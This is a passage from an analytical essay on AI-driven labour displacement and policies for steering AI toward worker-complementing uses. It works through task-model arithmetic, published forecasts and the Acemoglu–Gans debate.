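Suppose one technology gives an output of 100, with 55 for workers and 45 for owners of capital. Another gives 99, with 60 for workers and 39 for owners. Steering toward the second gives workers 5 more and lowers total output by 1. The government could instead keep the first technology, tax the owners and pay the workers 5. If a tenth of the tax is lost in the transfer, the government has to collect 5.6 and the loss is 0.6, which is less than the loss from steering. If 30% is lost, it has to collect 7.1 and the loss is 2.1, so steering loses less. The two losses are equal when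 a sixth of the tax is lost.

This fits Korinek and Stiglitz's general result in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) that steering is worth more where the safety net is less efficient. They also find that as technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering first increase, then decline past a critical threshold, and the best policy moves toward redistribution. In the example, if the worker-friendly technology reduced output by 10 units instead of 1 to give workers the same 5, redistribution would lose less output unless it wasted more than two-thirds of the money.

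In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek argues that societies should steer AI toward helping workers now, to buy time to build institutions for an economy in which labour earns much less. His suggestions include a basic income that grows automatically with non-labour income. He also thinks that the value of an innovation depends on how well off the affected workers are, so a tool that raises cleaners' pay would count for more than one that raises engineers' pay by the same amount. The definition of pro-worker AI does not take into account how well off the workers are.

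This is a better argument for steering than the claim that steering is always worthwhile, but it also limits when steering is justified. Redistribution maintains workers' incomes but not the demand for their labour. Past the threshold, a government that cares about workers would stop trying to maintain the wage bill.

### The nine proposals

In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues proposed nine policies for the United States. The first four are meant to change which technology exists, and the other five mostly change the incentives of the people who develop, buy or use it.

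| Proposal | How it would work | Must officials judge tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on health care and education | Public purchasing and payment rules | Yes |
| AI expertise in government | A federal unit that advises agencies | Helps them to judge |
| Research grants | Fund work on human–AI collaboration | Yes |
| Competitive prizes | Reward results instead of fixed specifications | Only the results |
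| Tax reform | Equalise taxes on labour, equipment and software | No |
| Antitrust | Block mergers and predatory pricing | No |
| Worker voice | Give unions and others a say; limit surveillance | Partly |
| Protection of expertise | Give workers rights over data from their work | No |
| Looser licensing | Let more people do tasks reserved for professionals | No |

Government purchasing could be the largest lever. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and public insurance programmes paid 43% of it. Public money also covers 92% of spending on schools. The federal government put about $3 billion a year into AI research between 2022 and 2024, roughly one seven-hundredth of what public insurance spent on health care. Government has used this power before. After a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, the share using them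 rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade.

That shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that officials can achieve the effect on workers they intend. One proposal is for public insurers to pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. This could be very good for patients and nurses, but it would partly be expertise-levelling, which Acemoglu and colleagues class as having an ambiguous effect on workers. The same goes for looser licensing, which they support because incumbents would otherwise block newly capable competitors.

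Research grants are small compared with private AI development, and industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Acemoglu and colleagues still think $3 billion is enough to make a difference. Their claim is most plausible for research that companies have little reason to pay for, such as general knowledge about how people and AI systems work together. Prizes would avoid committing to one design, but Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that American politics would tolerate the failure of many publicly funded firms, which China allows under its industrial policy.

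Benchmarks are a cheaper way to influence researchers. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* argues that the usual tests, which compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone, push developers toward replacement. The paper cites earlier work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that making a system more accurate on its own can make the human–AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict when a complex system will fail. The paper proposes three stages:

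1. Developers first screen systems with ordinary automated tests.
2. They then use simulated human partners, which are quicker and cheaper than real people but underrepresent their biases, tiredness and diversity.
3. Systems close to release are tested with real participants.

The proposed scores cover the team's results, what the person learns and how well the person and the AI communicate. Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson made a similar proposal in 2025 that included randomised trials and permanent leaderboards. These tests would be useful and fairly cheap, but their effect on AI's direction is untested. Developers will compete on such a leaderboard only if customers or colleagues care about it.

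Tax reform has the most advantages of the incentive policies. It addresses a specific distortion, can be permanent, and doesn't require the government to predict what a tool will do. It also discourages so-so automation first. With equal tax rates, the software in the example above would no longer be worth buying in place of the worker. Cutting labour taxes also lowers what employers pay without lowering take-home pay, which weakens the incentive to automate as wages rise.

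Tax reform affects only close decisions, where AI and a person cost about the same. If AI does a task at a tenth of the cost of a person, a 20% tax difference won't change which one a firm uses. As AI gets cheaper, fewer decisions are close, and changing firms' choices takes a higher tax rate, which reduces output more.

The other incentive policies could encourage either AI that complements workers or AI that automates their work. More competition among developers might produce new business models or just cheaper automation. Rights over work data would make it more expensive to train AI on an expert's records, whether to replace the expert or to assist workers. Worker voice has the advantage of applying to how an employer uses a tool, which often matters more than the tool's design.

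### The case against steering

The most common objection is that officials don't know enough to predict which technologies will create jobs. AEI points out that spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis and that GPS made ride-hailing and delivery apps possible, though neither was designed to create jobs. A government that favoured tools for existing occupations might have missed both. Gans's *WTF is pro-worker AI* adds that policy should start from a mispriced cost, as climate policy starts from pollution. He calls the nine proposals a laundry list with no clear link to a cause.

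This objection is much stronger against choosing tools than against changing prices. The tax proposal is clearly linked to a cause, and so is the antitrust proposal if concentration really biases research. Gans is right about several of the others, such as AI expertise in government, which is sensible whatever direction AI takes. AEI's own recommendations are education and training, competitive markets and stronger safety nets. AEI is also confident that higher productivity will eventually raise wages, but in the task model that confidence is justified only under certain conditions, such as plenty of investment.

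The second objection is that a general-purpose model serves both automation and the creation of new tasks. The theory has scientists working on one or the other, but someone who makes a language model better at reasoning does both at once. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* describes an experiment by Zenan Chen and Jason Chan on creative work. When people used a language model as a sounding board for their own drafts, non-experts produced work closer in quality to that of experts. When the model wrote the main content, experts did worse because they anchored on its text. The same underlying technology could support both uses.

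If so, much of the choice of direction is made in the workplace rather than the laboratory. Grants for general AI capabilities then have little effect on direction, and policies on purchasing, taxes and worker voice matter more. Developers still make some relevant choices, such as whether a product asks its user questions or just delivers a finished result.

The third objection is that firms that hold back from automating can lose customers to those that automate, so appeals to individual companies are unlikely to achieve much. A national rule solves this among domestic firms but leaves foreign rivals. The best answer, which Gans reports in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, comes from *Power and Progress*, the 2023 book by Acemoglu and Johnson. Countries where labour has more power have made different choices about technology, and their businesses still compete globally. Gans finds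 this a compelling case against the idea that automation is inevitable. However, those choices were about older machines. If AI opens up much larger cost differences between firms, holding back will be more expensive, which is one reason Acemoglu wants governments to coordinate.

### Who should decide

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects seven questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October 2026, along with Gans's answer to each. The two agree more than one might expect. Gans writes that a human always chooses the objective of a machine-learning system, so the preferences of people in AI companies end up in products that everyone uses. Acemoglu asks whose objectives these are, and notes that the interests of AI leaders differ from those of American workers.

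Acemoglu argues that if AI will transform society, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He rejects the objections that voters understand too little, that politics is too polarised, and that competition between companies or countries provides enough discipline. Gans worries more that restrictions would prevent experiments. He describes Acemoglu's answer to unsafe AI as "walls on use", rules that would confine systems to safe domains, and objects that most current uses of AI would never have appeared under them. He would rather deal with problems as they arise.

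The walls are meant for safety, not employment, but the same disagreement applies to employment policy. Rules about what AI may do at work would prevent some bad uses, but also some of the experiments that create new tasks. A tax change would leave people free to experiment. But waiting to see what happens is riskier with jobs than with software, because a laid-off mechanic cannot go back to the old job once policymakers notice the problem.

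The dispute had become personal by then. On 17 August 2026, *The Economist* published an article calling Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing". Mindel (2026) explains in *Extraordinary Machine* that the article attacked both his research on institutions and his work on AI. Smith quotes the article's most relevant passage, in which an unnamed economist says that Acemoglu uses his models to support "populist policies that have been tried before and failed". Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reports that the article set off a wide debate.

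Mindel sided with Acemoglu, although she shares the criticism of his data on institutions. A reply in the Dhaka Courier argued that the article used doubts about his scholarship to weaken a worker-centred agenda instead of debating it openly. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) also defended him, but called his proposals "all too vague". That criticism is more telling than the anonymous quotation because it comes from a sympathetic socialist magazine. Several of the nine proposals have no budget, tax rate or test of success.

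Smith makes the more substantial criticism. Acemoglu's paper on birth rates implies that automation makes up for an ageing population by raising productivity and wages, and Smith argues that this contradicts Acemoglu's warning that automation lowers wages and does little for productivity. The task model allows both, since automation cuts costs more where workers are scarce. But the warning about wages then applies mainly to automation that cuts costs only a little, so it weakens as AI gets better and cheaper, provided that investment keeps up. The lower labour share remains a problem either way.

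## How much displacement steering could offset, by the model's own arithmetic

How much a steering policy has to achieve depends on how fast AI takes over tasks. The offset ratio (reinstatement divided by displacement) gives a simple way to work this out:

Growth of the wage bill = growth of output − displacement × (1 − offset ratio)

All the growth rates are per person per year. The equation leaves out the composition and substitution effects, which have been small in the United States. For 1987–2017 it gives 1.54% − 0.70% × 0.5, or 1.19%, compared with actual growth of 1.33%.

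A forecast needs more than this equation. Economists have measured some of the inputs fairly well and others hardly at all.

- The pace of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo put displacement at 0.70% a year for 1987–2017, but forecasts for AI differ from each other by a factor of more than ten.
- The pace of new tasks. Their figures for reinstatement are 0.35% a year for 1987–2017 and 0.47% for 1947–1987.
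- Cost savings. Field trials give some evidence for today's tools, but the savings will change as AI improves.
- The elasticity of substitution. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 between labour and capital within an industry. Other economists use 0.5 between tasks, and published estimates fall on both sides of one.
- The supply of capital. Economists have to choose how strongly it responds to higher returns, with little evidence about AI in particular.
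- The response of new tasks to policy. Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of innovation includes this response but gives it no value.

Steering depends on the last input. Acemoglu describes the remedy in terms that are hard to quantify. In a 2026 essay quoted in IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), he writes that the most important tool "is not a silver bullet policy" but a change of perspective.

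### A table of scenarios

We can still ask what steering would achieve if it succeeded. Suppose displacement stays at its 1987–2017 rate, doubles, or rises fivefold. Success could mean restoring the creation of new tasks to its postwar rate, or redirecting a tenth of current automation effort to creating new tasks.

The second version assumes that, at the 1987–2017 rates, moving effort from automation to new tasks raises reinstatement by as much as it lowers displacement. It also assumes that displacement speeds up because automation becomes easier to invent, while new tasks stay as hard to invent as before. Moving a tenth of the effort then always adds 0.07% a year of reinstatement, but the displacement it removes rises from 0.07% a year to 0.35%.

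The table is an illustration, not a forecast. All figures except the ratios are in percent per year, and the gap is the growth in output per person needed to keep the wage bill per person from falling.

| Scenario | Displacement | Reinstatement | Offset ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement as in 1987–2017 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 50% | 0.35 |
| – with postwar new tasks | 0.70 | 0.47 | 67% | 0.23 |
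| – with a tenth of effort moved | 0.63 | 0.42 | 67% | 0.21 |
| Displacement doubled | 1.40 | 0.35 | 25% | 1.05 |
| – with postwar new tasks | 1.40 | 0.47 | 34% | 0.93 |
| – with a tenth of effort moved | 1.26 | 0.42 | 33% | 0.84 |
| Displacement times five | 3.50 | 0.35 | 10% | 3.15 |
| – with postwar new tasks | 3.50 | 0.47 | 13% | 3.03 |
| – with a tenth of effort moved | 3.15 | 0.42 | 13% | 2.73 |

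Restoring the postwar rate of new tasks would narrow the gap between displacement and reinstatement by 0.12 percentage points a year, however fast automation proceeds. That is a third of the gap at the recent pace of displacement, but only 4% if displacement rises fivefold. After ten years of fivefold displacement, a labour share of 60% would fall to about 44% even with the postwar rate of new tasks, about half a percentage point higher than without it.

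Moving inventors out of automation has a larger effect as automation speeds up, because each one would otherwise have displaced more work. In the fivefold case, most of the improvement comes from less automation and only a sixth from new tasks. A programme whose stated aim is to create tasks for people would therefore work mainly by slowing automation.

On the same assumptions, for reinstatement to fully offset displacement, a quarter of automation effort would have to move to human-complementing tasks if displacement continued at its recent pace, half if displacement doubled, and three-quarters if it rose fivefold. These shares are probably too low, because the resulting higher wages would draw some inventors back to automation.

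### How far productivity could fill the gap

Output per person grew by 1.54% a year in 1987–2017, more than enough to fill the gap in the first two groups of scenarios. In the fivefold case, it would have to grow twice as fast to keep the wage bill level, and by almost 4.5% a year for the wage bill to grow at its recent rate of 1.33% a year.

Automation provides some of this growth itself. In the simple version of the model, with an elasticity of one and fixed capital, automation that displaces 1% of labour demand adds this much to output:

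Productivity effect = labour share × log cost saving

With a labour share of 60% and a saving of 30%, each 1% of displacement raises output by 0.21%. The fivefold case would therefore raise output by about 0.75% a year, which is less than a quarter of its gap.

For automation to fill the whole gap, the log cost saving has to equal (1 − offset ratio)/labour share. Without new tasks, the required cost saving is 81%, as in the earlier worked example. It falls to 78% at an offset ratio of 10%, 71% at 25% and 57% at 50%. New tasks therefore make workers less dependent on AI being very cheap, but only slightly at low offset ratios.

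The same formula gives the output lost by holding automation back. In the fivefold case, moving a tenth of the effort avoids 0.35% a year of displacement, but lowers output by about 0.07% a year if the machines would have saved 30%, and by about 0.17% if they would have saved 55%. If they would have saved more than 81%, preventing that automation lowers the wage bill. Steering is therefore best aimed away from automation that saves little, which is hard to identify when costs are falling quickly.

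### Forecasts of how many tasks AI will take over

Which group of rows is realistic? Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied four numbers to estimate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output for given amounts of labour and capital:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share

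MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Acemoglu used 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which multiply to a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, which multiply to 6.8%. No single assumption accounts for this tenfold difference, since even the input that differs most, the share of tasks exposed, differs only by a factor of three.

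Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of tasks that AI performs after ten years, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. If AI replaced people in all of these tasks, it would displace about 0.5% a year on Acemoglu's numbers and 3% on Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu's rate is lower than the country's rate from all automation in the three decades before 2017. If older kinds of automation also continued at 0.70% a year, the total on his numbers would be about 1.2%, close to the doubled case. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give a rate close to the fivefold case.

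Acemoglu repeated his estimate in the July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He recalls predicting two years earlier that AI would replace people in no more than 5% of their work within ten years. He expected AI to be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20% of the work in the American economy, by the end of the 2020s. He guessed from the spread of electricity, computers and computer vision that firms would automate only about a quarter of that work within the ten years.

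He concedes in the essay that models have since advanced much faster than he and many others expected. He now bases his case for slow change mostly on adoption. His example is speech recognition, which he has used since 1997, when the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already about 95% accurate. Consumers got little benefit from better technology over the next two decades, as the company behind it changed hands and its later owners turned to medical and business customers.

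Progress in AI has weakened the forecast's estimate of what AI can automate more than its estimate of how quickly firms will use that ability. The best systems now do much more than simple office work, so the first estimate, 20%, looks too low. The pace of adoption is less clear, and one company's troubles with speech recognition are weak evidence about it.

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a task model to work out three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. They divide each task into instances, such as one contract review, because firms may use AI for some reviews and not others. The model starts with firms using AI for about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. This share rises to 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030, depending on the scenario.

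AI replaces the worker in half of these instances in the modest scenario, three-quarters in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one, and assists a worker in the rest. The share of work that AI takes over between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 lets us calculate displacement in the same units as before.

| Forecast | Work done with AI | Cost saving | Displacement from AI, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
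| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% after ten years | 27% | 0.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 30% after ten years | 40% | 3.0% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% by 2030 | 26% | 0.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% by 2030 | 36% | 2.3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% by 2030 | 55% | 7.4% |

The first two rows may overstate displacement because they assume that AI replaces people in every task it performs. The range is still very wide. In the extreme scenario, annual displacement is twice that in the fivefold case, and restoring the postwar rate of new tasks would offset only about 6% of it.

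### Labour income when few new tasks appear

Korinek and colleagues account for new tasks with a "reinstatement ratio", their term for the offset ratio. They set it at 0.5 in the modest scenario, 0.25 in the substantial one, and zero in the extreme one. They cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1987–2017 for the 0.5 value.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
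| Reinstatement ratio (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Labour income rises slightly even in the extreme scenario, where AI creates no new tasks. Labour's share of income falls to three-quarters of its former level, but the economy is almost a third larger, so the two changes nearly cancel. By this measure labour demand could stay up without reinstatement. But this requires a capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI, and it involves a large transfer of income between workers. The wage bill in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) is 31% lower than without AI. Unemployment reaches 11.9% overall and 17.9% among cognitive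 workers.

The scenarios are "not predetermined", as the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). But comparing them is a poor way to estimate what steering would add, because the faster scenarios combine a lower reinstatement ratio with more automation and larger savings. Isolating the effect of new tasks requires holding automation and savings fixed.

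Korinek and colleagues give a closed-form solution, so this is easy to do for the substantial scenario. The figures below come from putting different values into their equations, without the parts on unemployment and innovation. The second row uses their own assumptions. (Their full model gives a wage gain of 2.1% and a GDP gain of 8.3% for that row.)

| Reinstatement ratio | Share of AI use that replaces workers | Labour share | Average wage, compared with no AI | GDP, compared with no AI |
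|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 54.4% | +0.5% | +10.9% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 56.1% | +1.7% | +8.9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 57.8% | +2.9% | +6.9% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 57.3% | +2.6% | +7.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 58.4% | +3.3% | +6.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 61.1% | +4.9% | +3.0% |

Doubling the ratio from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the average wage by a little over 1%. Cutting the share of AI use that replaces workers from 75% to 50% has a slightly smaller effect. These gains are worthwhile policy goals, but they are modest compared with the differences between the scenarios.

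With displacement at 2.3% a year, even a reinstatement-to-displacement ratio of 0.25 requires new tasks to reinstate labour at almost 0.6% a year, faster than the postwar rate. A ratio of 0.5 requires 1.1%. Assuming a constant ratio is less cautious than it sounds, because it means that new tasks appear faster whenever automation speeds up. If they appeared at the postwar rate instead, the ratio would be about 0.2, even if all of them went to offsetting AI and none to offsetting older kinds of automation.

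GDP grows less when people keep more tasks because investors build fewer machines. The table probably overstates this effect, because Korinek and colleagues assume that a new task costs as much as existing human work and adds nothing else to output, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's version new tasks raise productivity. But Korinek and colleagues also assume that people start doing each new task as soon as it appears, which favours workers.

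### Why the supply of capital matters so much

All the wage figures in the table depend on how quickly the capital stock can grow. Korinek and colleagues assume it rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental rate, a fairly high value they chose because data centres take only a year or two to build and attract money from around the world.

If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the average wage in the substantial scenario would rise by about 5.5%, almost regardless of the number of new tasks. Steering would then raise the labour share but barely affect average pay. With a fixed capital stock, the wage falls unless the offset ratio is above about 0.7. New tasks therefore matter most for pay when capital is scarce, which is more likely during a rapid transition than after it.

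*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* also distinguishes pay from the labour share, using repeated simulations of a different task-based model. In those simulations, policy can influence wages and the labour share partly independently. The labour share is sensitive to capital per worker, while wages respond to the stock of knowledge. A government that judged steering by the labour share alone could therefore miss much of what happens to pay.

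New tasks can have a larger effect in simulations over a longer period. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which machines go from doing half of all tasks to nearly all. Without new tasks, the labour share settles at about 40%. In what Wossnig calls the balanced case, it recovers to about 60%, and one of his charts runs up to 67%.

The difference of 20 percentage points or more shows how much reinstatement could matter if automation goes that far. Wossnig chooses the strength of reinstatement himself, so the difference is not an estimate of what policy can do. The new tasks in his model are as productive as the ones machines took over, so they shift income to labour without directly reducing output. Output is still somewhat lower with more reinstatement, because workers save less of their income than owners of capital do, so the economy accumulates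 less capital.

Wossnig also models part of the displacement as unemployment. If there are no new tasks and most displaced workers end up jobless, unemployment approaches half the workforce. If reinstatement is balanced and a moderate share of them end up jobless, it settles between 10% and 20%. He concludes that optimists and pessimists disagree about the balance between displacement and new tasks, rather than about how powerful the technology is.

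Forecasters seem to disagree along similar lines. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

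### A direction and an accounting rule

In the task model, more new tasks raise the labour share for a given amount of automation, and usually raise wages too. The model also has an accounting rule that connects displacement, new tasks and output growth.

The model's arithmetic does not predict how much labour demand a steering policy would preserve. Both Wossnig and Korinek and colleagues assume a level of reinstatement, so their results show what extra new tasks would be worth but not how to get them. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults to build a scenario from public expectations. They asked when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, how often it would replace workers, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new job. They did not ask how many new tasks AI would create, and kept their own ratio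 of 0.25.

Economists could estimate how policy affects new tasks by comparing similar industries or regions, only some of which receive a subsidy or tax change, and tracking their labour shares and new job titles for several years. The results might arrive too late to be useful if AI spreads as quickly as in the faster scenarios.

Until then, the accounting rule is most useful for testing claims about steering. Anyone who expects new tasks alone to offset displacement in the substantial scenario has to explain how those tasks could appear at 2.3% a year, almost five times the postwar rate. At Acemoglu's much slower pace of automation, new tasks appearing at the postwar rate would offset the displacement from AI, but not the displacement from older technology as well.

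## Jobs whose tasks cannot be separated

Forecasts of displacement usually start by counting the tasks that AI could take over. This approach assumes that a firm can assign each task separately to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. In many jobs it can't, because a mistake in one task can ruin the others, work takes time to hand over and check, and employers hire people for whole jobs. As a result, the task model tends to overstate displacement in jobs that AI has only partly automated, and to overstate the chance that people will keep a task because they are better at it.

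### When quality multiplies

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one weak component can destroy the value of everything else. He called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to partly automated jobs.

Suppose an engine overhaul consists of five tasks, each done at a quality between 0 and 1, and its value is $10,000 multiplied by all five qualities. If a mechanic does every task at 0.90, the overhaul is worth $5,905. If AI then does four of the tasks at 0.99, any given improvement in the mechanic's remaining task is worth (0.99/0.90)⁴, or 1.46, times as much as before.

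| Quality of the other four tasks | Value of the overhaul, mechanic at 0.90 | Gain if the mechanic improves to 0.95 | Loss if a machine at 0.80 replaces the mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $3,686 | $205 | $410 |
| 0.90 | $5,905 | $328 | $656 |
| 0.99 | $8,645 | $480 | $961 |

The last column shows why the firm can't decide about the fifth task separately. If the machine would save $800 in labour costs, the firm should use it when the other tasks are at 0.90, because the loss in quality is only $656. At 0.99 the loss is $961, so automating the other four tasks well gives the firm a reason to keep the mechanic for the fifth. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that the usual measures of exposure to AI, which average over a job's tasks, overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

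In the ordinary model, the productivity effect also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable when machines do the others more cheaply. But the model cannot represent a machine that is cheap but slightly worse than a worker, and whose faults reduce the value of output more as the quality of the other tasks rises.

The mechanic is protected only while the machine is worse at the fifth task. Switching to a machine that does it at 0.99 adds $865 to the value of the overhaul, compared with $590 when the other tasks were at 0.90. The incentive to automate the last task has therefore also grown by 46%, and once it is automated, the mechanic's skill is worth nothing to the firm. Even before then, pay does not necessarily rise by 46%. That figure is the rise in the premium a firm would pay for a better mechanic over a worse one, and average pay also depends on how many people can do the task.

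Gans and Goldfarb assume that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide between tasks, so automating some leaves more for the rest, which they call the "focus" mechanism. If the mechanic used to spend an hour on each task and now spends all five on the last one, its quality might rise from 0.90 to 0.98. That would add $768 to the value of the overhaul, well above the $160 cost of four more hours at $40 each. If other engines are waiting, though, the airline does better to move the mechanic to those. If there are no other engines and extra care makes little difference, the airline needs only a fifth of the hours it used to pay for.

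A field experiment in *Automation Enables Specialization* supports the first part of this mechanism. Supermarket cashiers normally scan purchases and take payment, and those who scanned faster took longer to handle payments. When the experimenters relieved them of payments, they scanned over 10% faster. But at that speed, a shop with the same customers would need fewer hours of scanning.

Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, applies the same reasoning to a remark by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the time on strategy, and a better and cheaper service might attract more clients. Or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers. Gans adds that if firms can credibly threaten to automate the whole job, the effect on wages becomes hard to predict,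 because the worker may be more valuable but the firm also has a better alternative. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, reduces the question to how strongly demand responds to price and how many tasks the job contains.

Radiology is the usual example of a job in which employment has held up. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), observes that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and their numbers are still growing, although he knows of no identified task at which they beat AI. He suggests that the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. But growing demand for scans and rules about who may sign a diagnosis could also explain the growth in radiologist numbers without a new theory of tasks.

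When a tool leaves one task to people, the value of doing that task better depends heavily on how well the tool does the rest. If it does the other four tasks at a quality of 0.80, an improvement in the human task is worth 38% less than before any automation. A designer who wants the reserved task to pay well should therefore make the automated tasks as good as possible and reserve a task at which machines are likely to stay worse than people for some time.

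### Chains of steps

Quality is one reason why tasks depend on each other. Another is that somebody has to check what AI produces. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. A firm can also let AI do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last one. They call this a chain. If any step in the chain fails, AI has to start the chain again, so:

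Expected human time for a chain = time to check the last step / product of the success rates of all its steps

Steps 2 to 4 in the table below come from their example, with the times read here as minutes. Step 1 is added here to show what happens to the dividing point between human and machine tasks.

| Step | By hand | One check of AI's work | AI success rate | AI on this step alone | AI time / time by hand |
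|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 50% | 12.0 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | 0.56 |

If each step is assigned separately, only step 4 is worth giving to AI, and the four steps take 10 + 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 45.4 minutes of human time. If AI does steps 2 to 4 as a chain, a person only has to check step 4. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), so it takes about 3.9 attempts on average, at four minutes each, or 15.6 minutes. Doing step 1 by hand adds 10 minutes, for a total of 25.6. Adding step 1 to the chain instead would double the number of attempts and raise the total to 31.2 minutes.

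In the cheapest arrangement, AI does step 3, which a person could do in about half the time, while the person keeps step 1, where the human advantage is much smaller. The task model ranks steps by how well AI does them relative to people, which here gives the order 4, 2, 1, 3. No single threshold in that order can assign step 3 to AI and leave step 1 to the person. AI does step 3 because it lies between two steps that are worth automating together. The task model relies on comparative advantage to keep people in work, but comparative advantage does not protect a step in that position from automation.

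Other positions in a workflow protect people more than the model implies. In another example from the paper, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A measure of exposure that counts steps would give both workflows the same score, because their steps are identical.

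All this assumes that further attempts by AI cost the firm nothing and that the person checking the result notices every failure. If the checker can miss a faulty result, long chains are riskier than calculated.

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot, matched to the task lists of American occupations. The tasks that AI did came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than when they shuffled the tasks at random. When they compared similar tasks or related occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or just after, a substantial difference given that AI did only 13% of tasks overall. One weakness is that the occupational lists don't record the order of work, so a language model had to supply it. They also studied 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had written down.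 For a given share of steps suitable for AI, it did less of the work when those steps were scattered. They found no clear effect of this kind in the occupational data.

These are correlations, and the chains are short. The usage data come from a 2025 publication, and newer AI agents can carry out many more steps before anyone checks on them. If Demirer and colleagues are right, chains should get longer as AI becomes more reliable, and the change should come in jumps. In one two-step example, the firm uses no AI until AI quality reaches 0.5 on their scale, then uses it for the easy step alone, and at about 0.92 starts using it for both steps.

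A tool that reserves step 3 for people would be hard to sell. The step takes six minutes, but keeping it human breaks the chain of automated steps and adds almost 20 minutes to the work. The extra work keeps up demand for labour at a given level of output, but it also gives employers a strong reason to buy a different tool if they can. Reserving step 1 changes nothing, since the firm would leave it to a person anyway. Keeping a task human adds less work at the beginning or end of a run of automated steps than in the middle, even when the middle step is the one people do best.

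### Learning from the rest of the job

Doing one task can also make a person better at the next one. Philip Trammell gives an example in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). A programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it, and an AI system takes over the writing. If the programmer is only half as productive when debugging code they didn't write, debugging takes the whole day and the AI saves no time.

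If a programmer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing code and debugging it, the task model predicts that automating the writing will free four hours. In Trammell's example it frees none, so the model greatly overestimates displacement at this stage. If AI then learns to debug as well, all eight hours are freed at once. *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell 2026) shows more generally that automating the first few tasks in such a cluster has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the others. Automating the remaining tasks has a much larger effect.

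He offers this as one reason why AI's ability to do many small tasks had not yet produced large productivity gains. The explanation is plausible, and it makes the lack of early effects less reassuring. If AI automates half of a job without displacing workers, that doesn't show that automating the other half would be harmless too. In programming, AI systems now test and correct code as well as write it, so the protection that inseparable tasks give programmers is already weaker.

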